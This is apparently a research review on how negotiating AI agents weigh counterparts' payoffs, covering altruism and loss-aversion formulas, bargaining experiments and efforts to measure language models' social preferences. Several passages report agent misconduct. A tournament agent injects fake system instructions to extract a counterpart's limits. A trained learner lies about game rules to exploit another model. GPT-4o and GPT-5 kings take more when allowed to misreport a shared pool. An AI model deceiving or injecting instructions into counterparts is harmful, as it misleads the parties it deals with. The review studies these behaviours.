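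The minimum share the agent will accept falls quickly as its altruism weight w rises, from 13.3 at w = 0.1 to 5 at w = 0.2 and zero at w = 0.25 and above. If the agent refused a share of zero, it would gain 20 units and its counterpart would lose 80. At w = 0.25, the agent values those 80 units as much as its own 20.

When the same agent makes the offer, it asks a selfish counterpart for 80, the most that counterpart will concede, just as a selfish agent would. It does so because, as long as w is below 1, it values a unit for itself more than a unit for the other. If both agents have w = 0.25, whoever makes the last offer can take all 100, whereas two selfish agents would never end up with a split more unequal than 80 and 20.

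### Counting only the counterpart's losses

An agent could instead ignore the other's gains and mind only its losses:

U = x_own − λ · max(0, r − x_other)

The other party's payoff counts as a loss when it falls below the reference point r, and λ is the weight the agent puts on that loss. Suppose r = 30. If the talks fail, each party gets 20, which leaves the other 10 short of r, so the agent values failure at 20 − 10λ. A deal that gives the other at least 30 involves no loss, so the agent accepts any such deal that gives it at least 20 − 10λ. At λ = 0.25 this minimum is still 17.5, and the agent would accept a share of zero only if λ were at least 2.

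The loss term limits exploitation because it ignores any part of the counterpart's payoff above 30. An altruist with w = 0.25 considers everything the counterpart could gain from a deal, up to 80 units, while an agent with the loss term considers only the 10 units between 20 and 30. That agent therefore never gives up more than 10λ to save a deal, however much the counterpart would gain.

The loss term restrains a proposer less. Pushing a selfish counterpart from 30 to 20 gives the proposer 10 more units but lowers the proposer's utility by 10λ. If λ is below 1, the proposer still benefits and asks for 80, but if λ is above 1, it asks for 70 and leaves the counterpart 30.

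| Agent | Least it accepts | What it asks of a selfish counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| w = −1 | 50 | 80 |
| w = −0.5 | 40 | 80 |
| Selfish | 20 | 80 |
| w = 0.1 | 13.3 | 80 |
| w = 0.25 | 0 | 80 |
| λ = 0.25, r = 30 | 17.5 | 80 |
| λ = 1.5, r = 30 | 5 | 70 |

A λ high enough to restrain the agent's own offers also lowers its minimum below 10, which makes the agent easy to exploit. A designer could perhaps avoid this by applying the loss term when the agent makes an offer but not when it decides whether to walk away.

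Much also depends on who sets r. If r is 100, the counterpart is always short of it, and the formula becomes ordinary altruism with w = λ. A counterpart that could get r raised from 30 to 60 would lower the minimum of an agent with λ = 0.25 from 17.5 to 10. It would be safer to base r on something the counterpart cannot influence, such as a market price.

If r is the counterpart's expectation, this is the formula for guilt aversion. Nguyen and colleagues' guilt-averse learners therefore had a loss term of this kind, though they played stag hunt games and did not bargain. The agents in D3C also share losses, but D3C defines a loss as a payoff with the sign reversed, so gains count too.

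### Small networks that learned to bargain

The early experiments on negotiating agents used linear altruism with w = 1, which weights the counterpart's reward equally with the agent's own. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of small neural networks to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent valued each kind of item at 0 to 10 per piece and did not know the other's values. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If time ran out, both got nothing. Selfish agents trained on their own reward, and prosocial agents trained on the sum of both rewards.

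In one negotiation between prosocial agents, the pool held four peppers, five cherries and a strawberry. Agent A first asked for the cherries and the strawberry, then left the strawberry to agent B. The strawberry was worth 9 points to A and 10 to B, so an agent would make that concession only if its w, the weight it gives the other agent's points relative to its own, was at least 0.9. The final division gave the two agents a combined 73 points, the highest total possible.

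Some pairs could send each other strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start of training. Prosocial pairs reached 99 per cent of the highest possible total with symbols and 95 per cent without communication. Selfish pairs reached 75 per cent with symbols and 77 per cent without. Cao and colleagues also tried to predict the agents' hidden values from their messages. They got 81 per cent of agent B's values right for prosocial pairs and 25 per cent for selfish pairs, where chance was 20 per cent. They took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. But prosocial pairs had most of their advantage even without communication, so it came mainly from their preferences rather than their messages.

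Selfish agents could still bargain when they saw each other's proposals. Each agent then got more than half of the value it placed on the whole pool, roughly what people had achieved in a similar game.

In a further experiment, one agent learned to negotiate with a community of ten agents, one or five of which were prosocial. A selfish agent that could tell its partners apart by name took between 95 and 100 per cent of everything it valued when it dealt with a prosocial partner. When it could not tell them apart, its share ranged from 76 to 100 per cent, depending on who moved first and how they communicated. Prosocial agents gave so much away because both sides got zero if the talks failed, so an agent with w = 1 preferred any deal to none. It would have preferred each item to go to whoever valued it more, but holding out for that risked the whole deal.

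### Contracts with "prosocial" and selfish agents

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained agents to agree on which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each side gained points from some clauses and lost points from the others, with the good clauses adding up to 12 points and the bad ones to −12. Agents exchanged up to 30 offers and reached a deal when one repeated the other's offer. The table shows the results for pairs that had not trained together, with scores as a fraction of 12 points.

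| Pair | Deals reached | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial agents | 97.96% | 0.51 and 0.68 |
| One prosocial, one selfish | 90% to 93% | Prosocial 0.44 to 0.50, selfish 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Two selfish agents | 59.00% | 0.42 and 0.48 |

The gap between 97.96 and 59.00 per cent is larger than the effect of selfishness alone. When the agents had trained together, prosocial pairs reached a deal 96 per cent of the time and selfish pairs 88 per cent. In the selfish pairs, one agent had learned to give way and scored 0.54, while the other scored 0.69. When two selfish agents had not trained together, neither had learned to give way to the other, and both tended to hold out.

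The label "prosocial" is also misleading, because these agents' reward was closer to a rule about which deals are permissible. They earned their own points if both sides came out ahead and the contract was Pareto optimal, and otherwise lost half a point on the scale of the table. Among contracts that met both conditions, the size of the counterpart's gain made no difference, so a contract worth 11 points to them and 1 to the counterpart was better for them than one worth 8 to each.

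The prosocial agents did not follow the rule very well. In one negotiation, two prosocial agents agreed on a contract worth 10 points to one and 5 to the other, although one clause took a point from each of them. When one of the pair was selfish, it refused that clause, and they settled on 11 and 6. Among strangers, only 64 per cent of deals between prosocial agents met the standard they had trained on, compared with 95 per cent of those between selfish agents.

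Sunder and colleagues also had 38 coworkers play against the agents. Selfish agents scored only slightly higher than prosocial ones (0.58 and 0.61 versus 0.57 and 0.58), but people scored much lower against them (0.39 and 0.44 versus 0.57 and 0.62), partly because more of those negotiations failed. However, the players had an incentive to outscore the agent, which rewards something close to w = −1. People bargaining for a real contract might have conceded sooner.

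In the study by Sunder and colleagues, only the "meta agent" was rewarded for the other side's points. They trained it on the sum of both scores to choose, at each turn, which of the four other agents should make the offer. It learned to start with a selfish agent and move on to the generous ones if there was still no deal. People scored 0.56 against it, and it scored 0.57.

### Greedy and selfless by instruction

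Developers can prompt a language-model negotiator to consider others' interests rather than train it to do so. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told agents to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them play 2,700 ultimatum games using six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The proposer had up to five attempts to offer a split of $10 that the responder would accept.

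The agents usually chose a strategy that matched their instructions. Greedy proposers opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, and selfless ones with a generous strategy in 740 of 899. (Yadav and colleagues corrected this part of their analysis in October 2026 because the original compared some combinations that never occurred.) But the agents applied these strategies mildly. Greedy proposers received 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, although the researchers expected them to ask for at least 70 per cent, based on experiments with people. When selfless responders accepted offers they labelled unfavourable, they still received $4.37 on average.

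Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models reluctant to be extreme, but they did not test models without that training. Bargaining explains part of the greedy agents' shortfall. By the study's standard, a greedy proposer should want 70 per cent and a greedy responder 60, so two agents who held to it could never agree. Greedy pairs agreed in 94 per cent of games, so at least one agent in each of those games must have accepted less than the standard. Bargaining does not explain all of the shortfall, however, because greedy proposers' opening offers, made before anyone had refused them, also missed their expected range by more than fair proposers' offers did.

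Two selfless agents have the opposite problem, because each leaves too much to the other. The proposer should keep at most 30 per cent and the responder should take at most 40, so at least 30 per cent is left that neither will accept. Like the two full altruists in Geary and Gouk's traffic game, they obstruct each other by deferring.

A prompt of this kind specifies a style of dividing money, which is hard to translate into a value of w. A proposer with any w below 1 would ask for as much as it thought the responder would accept. A greedy agent that opens at $6.50 might therefore have a high w, a cautious estimate of what the responder will accept, or a habit of offering about half.

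### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that cares about its counterpart has to know what the counterpart values. Selfish negotiators need the same knowledge to work out which concessions will get the most in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use it to choose concessions this way. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. In some conditions, the prompts for one or both agents included which terms mattered most to the other side. The utilities below run from 0 for walking away to 1 for an agent's ideal contract.

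| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller had understood the information, since its written reasoning usually named the buyer's priorities correctly and early. But it then moved its offers towards what the buyer wanted without asking for anything comparable in return. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the model or the interior, buyers got their way in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave in on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared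 about price.

A simpler explanation than concern for the buyer is that the model accommodates whatever preference it has in view. Nobody had told the sellers to be kind, and the buyers, who were copies of the same model, tended to move against what they believed the seller wanted. On the figures above, a seller who made that trade deliberately would have a w of at least 0.64 if the two utility scales were comparable, but they are not. Cosentino and colleagues also required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. With this template, informed agents failed to reach a deal 20 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent without it, and the deals they did reach were no more efficient.

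The seller's loss is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is less certain than the buyer's gain. The averages also seem to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the buyer averages about 0.56 whether or not the seller is informed, and the only effect of the information is to hurt the seller. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, but neither model is among the strongest of 2026.

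Concessions are poor evidence of concern in other settings too. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. With three colours, GPT-4o agents achieved 62 per cent of the highest possible gains, and people 59 per cent. The GPT-4o agents made cautious offers that gave the others a good deal and were usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer but failed more often. Agents programmed to maximise their own expected gain made the greediest offers, which the others often refused, yet these groups achieved the most, at 74 to 80 per cent. Greedy offers probably did little harm because a refusal used up only one of nine turns.

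### Warm words and concern for the result

Refusals matter more when the other side can leave. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) reports a tournament in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated over a chair, a tenancy and a job, and either side could walk away. An early version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in *PNAS* in 2026 covers more than 180,000.

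Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each prompt for warmth, which they defined as being friendly, sympathetic and understanding of the other side's needs. In the negotiations over several issues, agents with warm prompts earned more points for themselves than agents with cold prompts because they closed more deals. When a negotiation did end in a deal, agents with warm prompts earned fewer points than those with cold prompts.

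This pattern can arise without any concern for the counterpart's result. Suppose that, in the 100-unit bargain, a polite agent gets a deal worth 45 units in 90 per cent of its negotiations, while a rude agent gets one worth 55 units in 60 per cent of its own. Each falls back on 20 units when there is no deal. The polite agent averages 42.5 units and the rude one 41, so a purely selfish designer would choose the polite agent.

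One of the successful agents had instructions of this kind. According to MIT Sloan (2026), where several of the researchers work, the prompt for "Therapist 2.0" told the agent to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it had learned by listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. Its manner was warm, but its w was presumably close to zero. "The Art of the Deal", which was told that only winning mattered, had much the same objective but a ruthless manner. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it claimed little value. The two agents differed in manner, since neither gave weight to the counterpart's outcome.

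Warm agents may have earned less per deal because they conceded more. Another possible reason is that they completed difficult negotiations that would have broken down with a cold agent, and any agent would probably earn less from such deals. The prompts were also not assigned at random, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones in other ways.

Negotiation researchers often treat an agent's manner and its concern for the counterpart as the same thing. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting agents' warmth and dominance on continuous scales, and they place "concern for other" on the warmth scale along with empathy. They accept that an agent's warm behaviour need not reflect a stable disposition like a person's. But even when an agent's disposition is perfectly stable, its manner may not match its concern. In the 100-unit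 bargain, a charming selfish agent always rejects a final offer of 15, while a curt agent with w = 0.2 always accepts it. An experiment could vary the tone and the objective in the prompt separately, and measure concern by which final offers an agent accepts after the conversation has ended.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may also matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly it is treated. Concern for the counterpart's outcome would matter more in that case, because a counterpart that has no good alternative has no other protection.

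A caring agent also has more to lose if the counterpart learns its limits. Another strong performer in the tournament, "Inject+Voss", sent messages disguised as system instructions that asked the counterpart to list its offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. In the 100-unit bargain, a selfish agent that complies reveals a minimum of 20 and can still get that much, while an agent with w = 0.25 reveals a minimum of zero.

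### Training reciprocity instead of concern

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to get agents to cooperate without adding the other agent's payoff to their reward. One of their games, Trust-and-Split, descends from Cao and colleagues' negotiation game. Two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent privately holds a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If their claims add up to more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to the claims.

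Over many rounds, both players do best by telling the truth and letting the player with the winning hand take all ten coins, which averages 50 points a round for each. If both always claim all ten coins, they average 27.5 points each.

Piche and colleagues found that language models trained only on their own reward learned to claim everything, in every model family they used. The models often reported their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins. A shared language was therefore not enough to make selfish agents cooperate.

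The alternative method is Advantage Alignment, which Juan Duque and colleagues developed for small networks. In reinforcement learning, an action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent could have expected in that situation. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment strengthens the action at step t in proportion to

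A_own(t) + βγ · A_other(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A_own(k)

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k, γ discounts distant steps, and β sets the strength of the extra term. If recent steps have gone well for the agent, the sum is positive, and training strengthens actions that benefit the other. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative, and training strengthens actions that hurt the other. With a fixed altruism weight, A_other(t) would always have the same positive multiplier. Here the multiplier changes sign with how the agent has fared, and the agent learns something like tit for tat.

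The formula comes from a selfish calculation. It assumes that the other player tends to choose whatever benefits it most, so an agent can gain by rewarding the other player for treating it well. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Training | With its own kind | Against a selfish agent | What the selfish agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
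| Sum of both rewards (w = 1) | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards cooperate almost perfectly with each other but lose heavily to selfish ones, as in 2018. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation and avoids most of that loss. Training on the sum would still earn an agent more if over about 51 per cent of the agents it met were trained the same way and the rest were selfish. The average of 41.6 comes from eight runs, two of which produced greedy agents. If those two scored about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46.

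Piche and colleagues tested the agents' robustness by training new selfish agents against fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, the learner discovered that it could lie about the rules, claiming that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B often gave way. Against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner ended up cooperating, because that earned it the most points. But when the Advantage Alignment agents met partners that cooperated unconditionally, they took more for themselves, earning 44.9 points a round while their partners earned 37.1.

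The evidence comes from two-player games and one family of models, Qwen-2.5. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Simply prompting a model to reciprocate worked in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the games about dividing items. Training the agent requires access to the counterpart's rewards, which would be awkward for companies whose agents negotiate against each other. The finished agent doesn't need that access.

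Reciprocity also requires earlier interaction. If two agents make a single simultaneous choice and never meet again, there are no earlier steps, so the extra term is zero and Advantage Alignment is the same as selfish training. An agent trained that way would have no reason to leave a stranger more than the minimum of 20 in a single take-it-or-leave-it offer over the 100 units. An agent with a loss term and λ above 1 would leave 30.

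## Measuring the social preferences of language models

Researchers who train an agent on a weighted sum of two rewards know which weight they used. Nobody sets such a weight for an off-the-shelf language model, so researchers have to estimate its social preferences from its choices, as they would with a person.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

To estimate a preference, a researcher picks a utility function, adds a rule that turns utilities into probabilities, and looks for the parameter values that make the observed choices most likely. The usual rule is the logit:

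P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_cooperate − U_defect)/μ))

Here μ measures noise. An agent with μ near 0 almost always picks the option with the higher utility, and one with a very large μ picks either option with nearly equal probability.

Suppose a language model plays the 5-3-1-0 game 200 times and sees its partner's move first. It cooperates with 80 of 100 cooperators and 20 of 100 defectors. With a fixed altruism weight w, the utility of cooperating minus that of defecting is 3w − 2 against a cooperator and 4w − 1 against a defector. For any w between −1 and 1, the altruism model therefore predicts at least as much cooperation with defectors as with cooperators, so its best fit to these data is 50% cooperation with both. With inequity aversion, the utility differences are 5β − 2 and −5α − 1. If β is allowed to exceed α, the values β = 0.68, α = 0.08 and μ = 1 reproduce both cooperation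 rates.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, compares the two fits:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to those choices. Lower is better. Altruism scores 288 and inequity aversion 216, so inequity aversion wins despite its extra parameter.

The winning model's parameters can still be unreliable. The values β = 0.95, α = 0.35 and μ = 2 fit these choices equally well, because two cooperation rates cannot determine three parameters. Experimenters therefore vary the payoffs to constrain the parameters. The comparison also covers only the models chosen for it. For example, the rule "copy the partner's move 80 per cent of the time" scores 205 without using utilities.

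### GPT-4o and 112 people

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, estimated the social preferences of GPT-4o. The model played a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs, in 50 sessions. They compared its choices with those of 112 people who had played the same games in an earlier study by Van Leeuwen and Alger. GPT-4o returned cooperation 98 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for people. After a defection, the model cooperated 2 per cent of the time and people 6 per cent.

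Their utility function combines inequity aversion with *homo moralis*, so a single fit estimates α, β and κ. The last two columns of the table are for copies of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained further.

| | People | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained with κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (dislike of being behind) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| β (dislike of being ahead) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
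| κ (degree of morality) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| μ (noise) | 7.19 | 1.77 | 4.53 | 2.41 |

Taken literally, a β of 0.61 means that GPT-4o, when ahead, values one point for the other player as much as about 1.6 points for itself. I would not put much weight on the exact figure. A β of about 0.57 is enough to favour returning cooperation, returning money and offering an equal split in every version of these games, so only the model's rare departures from those choices can distinguish a β of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

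Lu and colleagues regard the estimates as a compact description of behaviour, not the model's true preferences. They suspect that GPT-4o may follow a rule such as "cooperate when possible". Its cooperation hardly changed with the payoffs, whereas the share of people who returned cooperation ranged from 15 to 50 per cent. It also kept cooperating at high rates when the prompt described it as purely self-interested. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same tasks, though they accepted ultimatum offers.

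### Training a known utility function into a model

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) and other earlier work had explored fine-tuning models on moral objectives. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each example showed the calculation of the best moves for a player who expected others to cooperate as often as people had. One copy learned from the choices of a selfish player, with α, β and κ all zero, and the other from those of a *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5 and no inequity aversion.

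These copies also test the estimation method, because their intended values are known. β should have been zero for both, but the estimates were 0.22 and 0.44, with standard errors of about 0.01 and 0.02. By this measure, the model trained to be selfish shows almost as much aversion to being ahead as people do. Either the training failed to instil the intended function or the fit estimated it incorrectly, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

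The selfish copy never returned cooperation, as intended, but it always cooperated when it moved first. In the version where T, R, P and S were 90, 45, 15 and 10, cooperating was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50, given the expectations it stated. Lu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model may have learned to cooperate first without learning the reason for it. They had selected examples in which a selfish player acts differently from other types, and in many of those, cooperating was the best first move.

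Behaviour carried over only partly to the other games. In the trust game, the selfish copy returned money in 55 per cent of cases, down from 95 per cent before training, although keeping it always paid more. It returned money more often when keeping it paid 90 than when keeping it paid 80. In the ultimatum game, accepting an unequal offer paid at least 15 points and rejecting it paid 10, so rejection is never the better choice under either utility function. The selfish copy rejected 44 per cent of unequal offers and the moral copy 51 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original GPT-4o.

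The two copies did differ in settings far from the training examples. Both copies and the original model agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. But the selfish copy became less willing to buy such a car if a family member was on board, while the moral copy did not. In a simulated market with a prompt that stressed competition, the selfish copy set the Nash equilibrium price, the moral copy priced well below it, and the original model priced slightly above it.

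### Risk-taking in pairs

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted competing models to each agent separately. In their task, nine locations lie in a row. Location L is worth L² points, but a predator may attack, which loses the player 10 points. Attacks are more likely further along the row. Agents learned the risks over 120 rounds alone, then played 60 rounds in pairs. Each partner named a location, and both received the outcome at the midpoint. All 800 agents were copies of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, with prompts that gave them different attitudes to risk. A sample of 764 people had done the same task.

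| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit: weight on the partner's expected choice | 53% | 68% |
| Best fit: bolder or more cautious in company | 29% | 21% |
| Best fit: ignores the partner | 18% | 11% |
| Average weight on the partner | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Weight of zero or below | 42% | 22% |

Okada and colleagues call the winning model "other-regarding", and its fitted weight measures how far an agent moves towards the location it expects its partner to choose. An agent might do this out of consideration for a partner who dislikes risk, or in deference to one who may know more about the predator. This weight is different from the w of the earlier sections, which can't be estimated here. The partners always receive the same payoff, so x_own + w · x_other is just (1 + w) · x_own, and every w above −1 leads to the same choice. The fitted value of 0.21 therefore shouldn't be compared with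 the threshold of 1/4 in the 5-3-1-0 game.

The weight also depended on the prompts. It averaged 0.39 when a cautious agent met a neutral one and 0.00 when a risk-seeking agent met a neutral one, although all the agents used the same model. The human benchmark also depends on how the likelihoods are calculated. The other-regarding model was the best fit for 90 per cent of people in the fits released with the human study, but for 68 per cent when Okada and colleagues calculated all the likelihoods in the same way.

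The clearest difference between people and agents was in reciprocity. When a partner moved one step, people tended to move about 0.15 of a step in the opposite direction, so that the two met in between. The agents' figure was 0.016, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both groups still ended up closer to their partners than they had started, so the averages alone would not have shown the difference in reciprocity.

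A fitted weight alone thus does not show that a model has a social preference. If it has one, its choices should stay the same when the wording or order changes but the payoffs do not. The same parameters should also describe its choices in different games, and its stated reasons should match those choices.

### Stability under rewording and reordering

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave the slider measure of SVO to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They asked each model either to choose as a participant or to predict a participant's choice, and listed the nine allocations in standard or reverse order.

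Reversing the list of allocations lowered the models' SVO on average. Scores fell for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-Nano but rose for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also moved from a self-interested score to a prosocial one when it predicted someone else's choice, at least in the standard order. The reversal is the better test of consistency, because the order of the allocations should not affect the answer, while choosing and predicting are different questions that may deserve different answers.

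Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, reaches a related conclusion about moral dilemmas. Models' verdicts shift with logically irrelevant changes, but according to Huang, these shifts do not come from changes in moral judgement. If that is right, models may have stable judgements despite giving unstable answers, and researchers could recover those judgements by averaging over orders and wordings.

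People also fail this test. They cooperate more when a game is called the "community game" than when the same game is called the "Wall Street game", and this is not usually taken to mean that they have no preferences. It is more useful to test whether models shift more than people do under the same changes, which can't be measured with a slider score from a single prompt.

### Consistency across games

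Saponara and colleagues also had the models play a Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a pot or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. Whoever takes it gets three quarters, the other player gets the rest, and the game ends. If both players pass to the end, they get nothing in one version and equal shares in another.

A player who expects the partner to take the pot at the next turn should pass at the first turn if its w is at least 0.2, at the third if w is at least 0.56, and at the fifth if w is at least 0.69. A model's stopping point could therefore give a range for its w, but only if the experimenter knows what the model expects its partner to do. A selfish first player would also pass if it thought the partner had more than a one-in-seven chance of passing too, because it could then take 90 points instead of 30.

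The models' play was fairly stable across prompts. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with equal shares at the end, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the pot from the third turn on. But slider scores did not predict how the models played. Confusion about the rules may partly explain this, since three of the eight models scored below 23 per cent on a comprehension test.

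Dictator games give a simpler measure, because the recipient makes no move. *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, describes experiments at the Higher School of Economics in Perm. People usually give 28 to 30 per cent of the money, and the models gave 41 to 68 per cent more than that, or roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the money. When the rules also allowed taking money from the recipient, the models did so 29 per cent less often than people.

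Not all models are this generous. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models. Four consistently gave more than people, two consistently gave less, and for the other four it depended on the stakes. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Offering the same amount in both makes sense if the amount is large enough that no one would refuse it. If the amount is small, it suggests that the model has overlooked the recipient's ability to refuse in the ultimatum game.

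### Stated reasons and actual choices

In ultimatum games, some models offer the responder considerably more than half. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) report in *How does AI Distribute the pie?* that these offers look altruistic but that the models' reasoning is about the risk of rejection. That risk is a weak justification for offering so much. A selfish proposer dividing 100 units does better by offering 60 instead of 50 only if the responder would accept an equal split less than 80 per cent of the time. A model that gives this reason either has a strange belief about responders or chose its offer on some other basis.

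Okada and colleagues asked their agents to divide the credit or blame after each round. People who put more weight on their partner were less inclined to claim credit and avoid blame. Among the agents, this relation disappeared once the analysis controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. The agents also gave the middle answer, an equal division, in 74 per cent of rounds, so their answers varied too little to show much of a relation with the weight they put on their partner.

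*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) finds closer agreement between models' reasons and their actions. It puts four copies of a model in charge of a shared pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to the original $120. In the versions with unequal power, one agent moves last. A "boss" has the same withdrawal limit as the others, while a "king" may take everything that remains and, in one version, may also misreport the size of the pool. Human annotators labelled 360 reasoning traces from six models as prosocial or individualistic.

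| GPT-4o's role | Boss game | King game | King may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate, prosocial traces | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| Boss or king, prosocial traces | 78% | 90% | 50% |
| Share of the remaining pool that the boss or king took | 12% | 30% | 48% |

When the king could misreport, GPT-4o's reasoning became less prosocial and it took more. GPT-5's reasoning as king became entirely individualistic in that version, and the share it took rose from 38 to 59 per cent. Each percentage of reasoning traces is based on only ten samples, and the models wrote their reasons before choosing, so writing them may have influenced the choice.

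These results fit badly with a fixed weight. Within a single round, an agent that takes $3 gains a quarter of a point, and each of the other three loses three quarters. Any agent with w above 1/9 should therefore take nothing, whether it is a peasant or a king. Later rounds complicate the calculation, and a king has seen what the others took. Still, an estimate of w from GPT-4o's behaviour as a peasant would have predicted that it would take less as king than it did.

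### Preference or imitation?

Petr Parshakov, who led the Perm study, told Российская газета that models have no preferences, emotions or motives and reproduce the kinds of decisions found in their training texts. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a brief on Araujo and Uhlig's work, likewise suggests that models may reject low offers because human writing dominates their training data.

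The evidence suggests that models are not imitating what people typically do. In Lu and colleagues' dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated on its first move 97 per cent of the time but predicted that other players would do so only 53 per cent of the time. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found a similar gap in dilemmas about whether to report someone. Models chose to report in over 90 per cent of cases, about as often as they judged it right, but predicted that people would do so in about half. The models could still be imitating what people praise or advise, which is common in written text, or their choices could result from later training to be helpful and harmless.

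A model that learned generosity by imitation could still have a preference for it, just as children can when they learn fairness from others. On Binmore's view, utility summarises consistent behaviour, so a model that passed the tests above would have a preference regardless of where the disposition came from. Most of the models in these studies would not pass. Hausman also requires that preferences explain choices together with beliefs, and Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's moves had little to do with its stated beliefs about the other player.

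Models are better at acting out a preference they are given. Saponara and colleagues put real participants' slider choices into the prompt and told the models to act accordingly. Models generally passed more often when the choices indicated a higher SVO. The average gap between the models' play and people's shrank by 36 per cent in the version with equal shares at the end and by 25 per cent in the other. In the latter, however, a player who tossed a coin at every turn still resembled people more closely than six of the eight models did. The results show that models can partly reproduce how a prosocial person plays, which is useful for simulating people. A model would also need this ability to imitate a prosocial person without sharing that person's preferences.

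A model may also recognise a famous experiment and give the answer it associates with that experiment. This would explain why GPT-4o's cooperation barely responded to the payoffs. Researchers can test for this by keeping the story of the Prisoner's Dilemma but changing the numbers so that "cooperating" hurts the partner. A model that gives weight to the partner's payoff should then stop cooperating, while one that has recognised the story may continue. Okada and colleagues' task is less open to this problem, because the human study appeared in 2026, after Meta had released Llama-3.3. In that task the agents gave less weight to their partners than people did, whereas GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people in the famous games. We would expect this difference if a game's fame inflates cooperation, but the models and tasks differ too much to prove it.

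Sycophancy, or eagerness to agree, could also produce generosity. Saponara and colleagues suggest that a correction for sycophancy may explain why GPT-5.4 passed less than GPT-5.1, though they have no direct evidence. Sycophancy could also explain the sellers' concessions in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations. A dictator game could separate sycophancy from concern for the recipient if the experimenter first mentioned admiring people who keep everything. A model that values the recipient's payoff should still give, while a sycophantic one should keep the money.

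## Choosing an agent's preferences when others respond to the choice

When other players can see an agent's preferences, they adjust their play in response. The agent's owner may therefore do better with an agent whose preferences differ from the owner's own. Economists call this strategic delegation.

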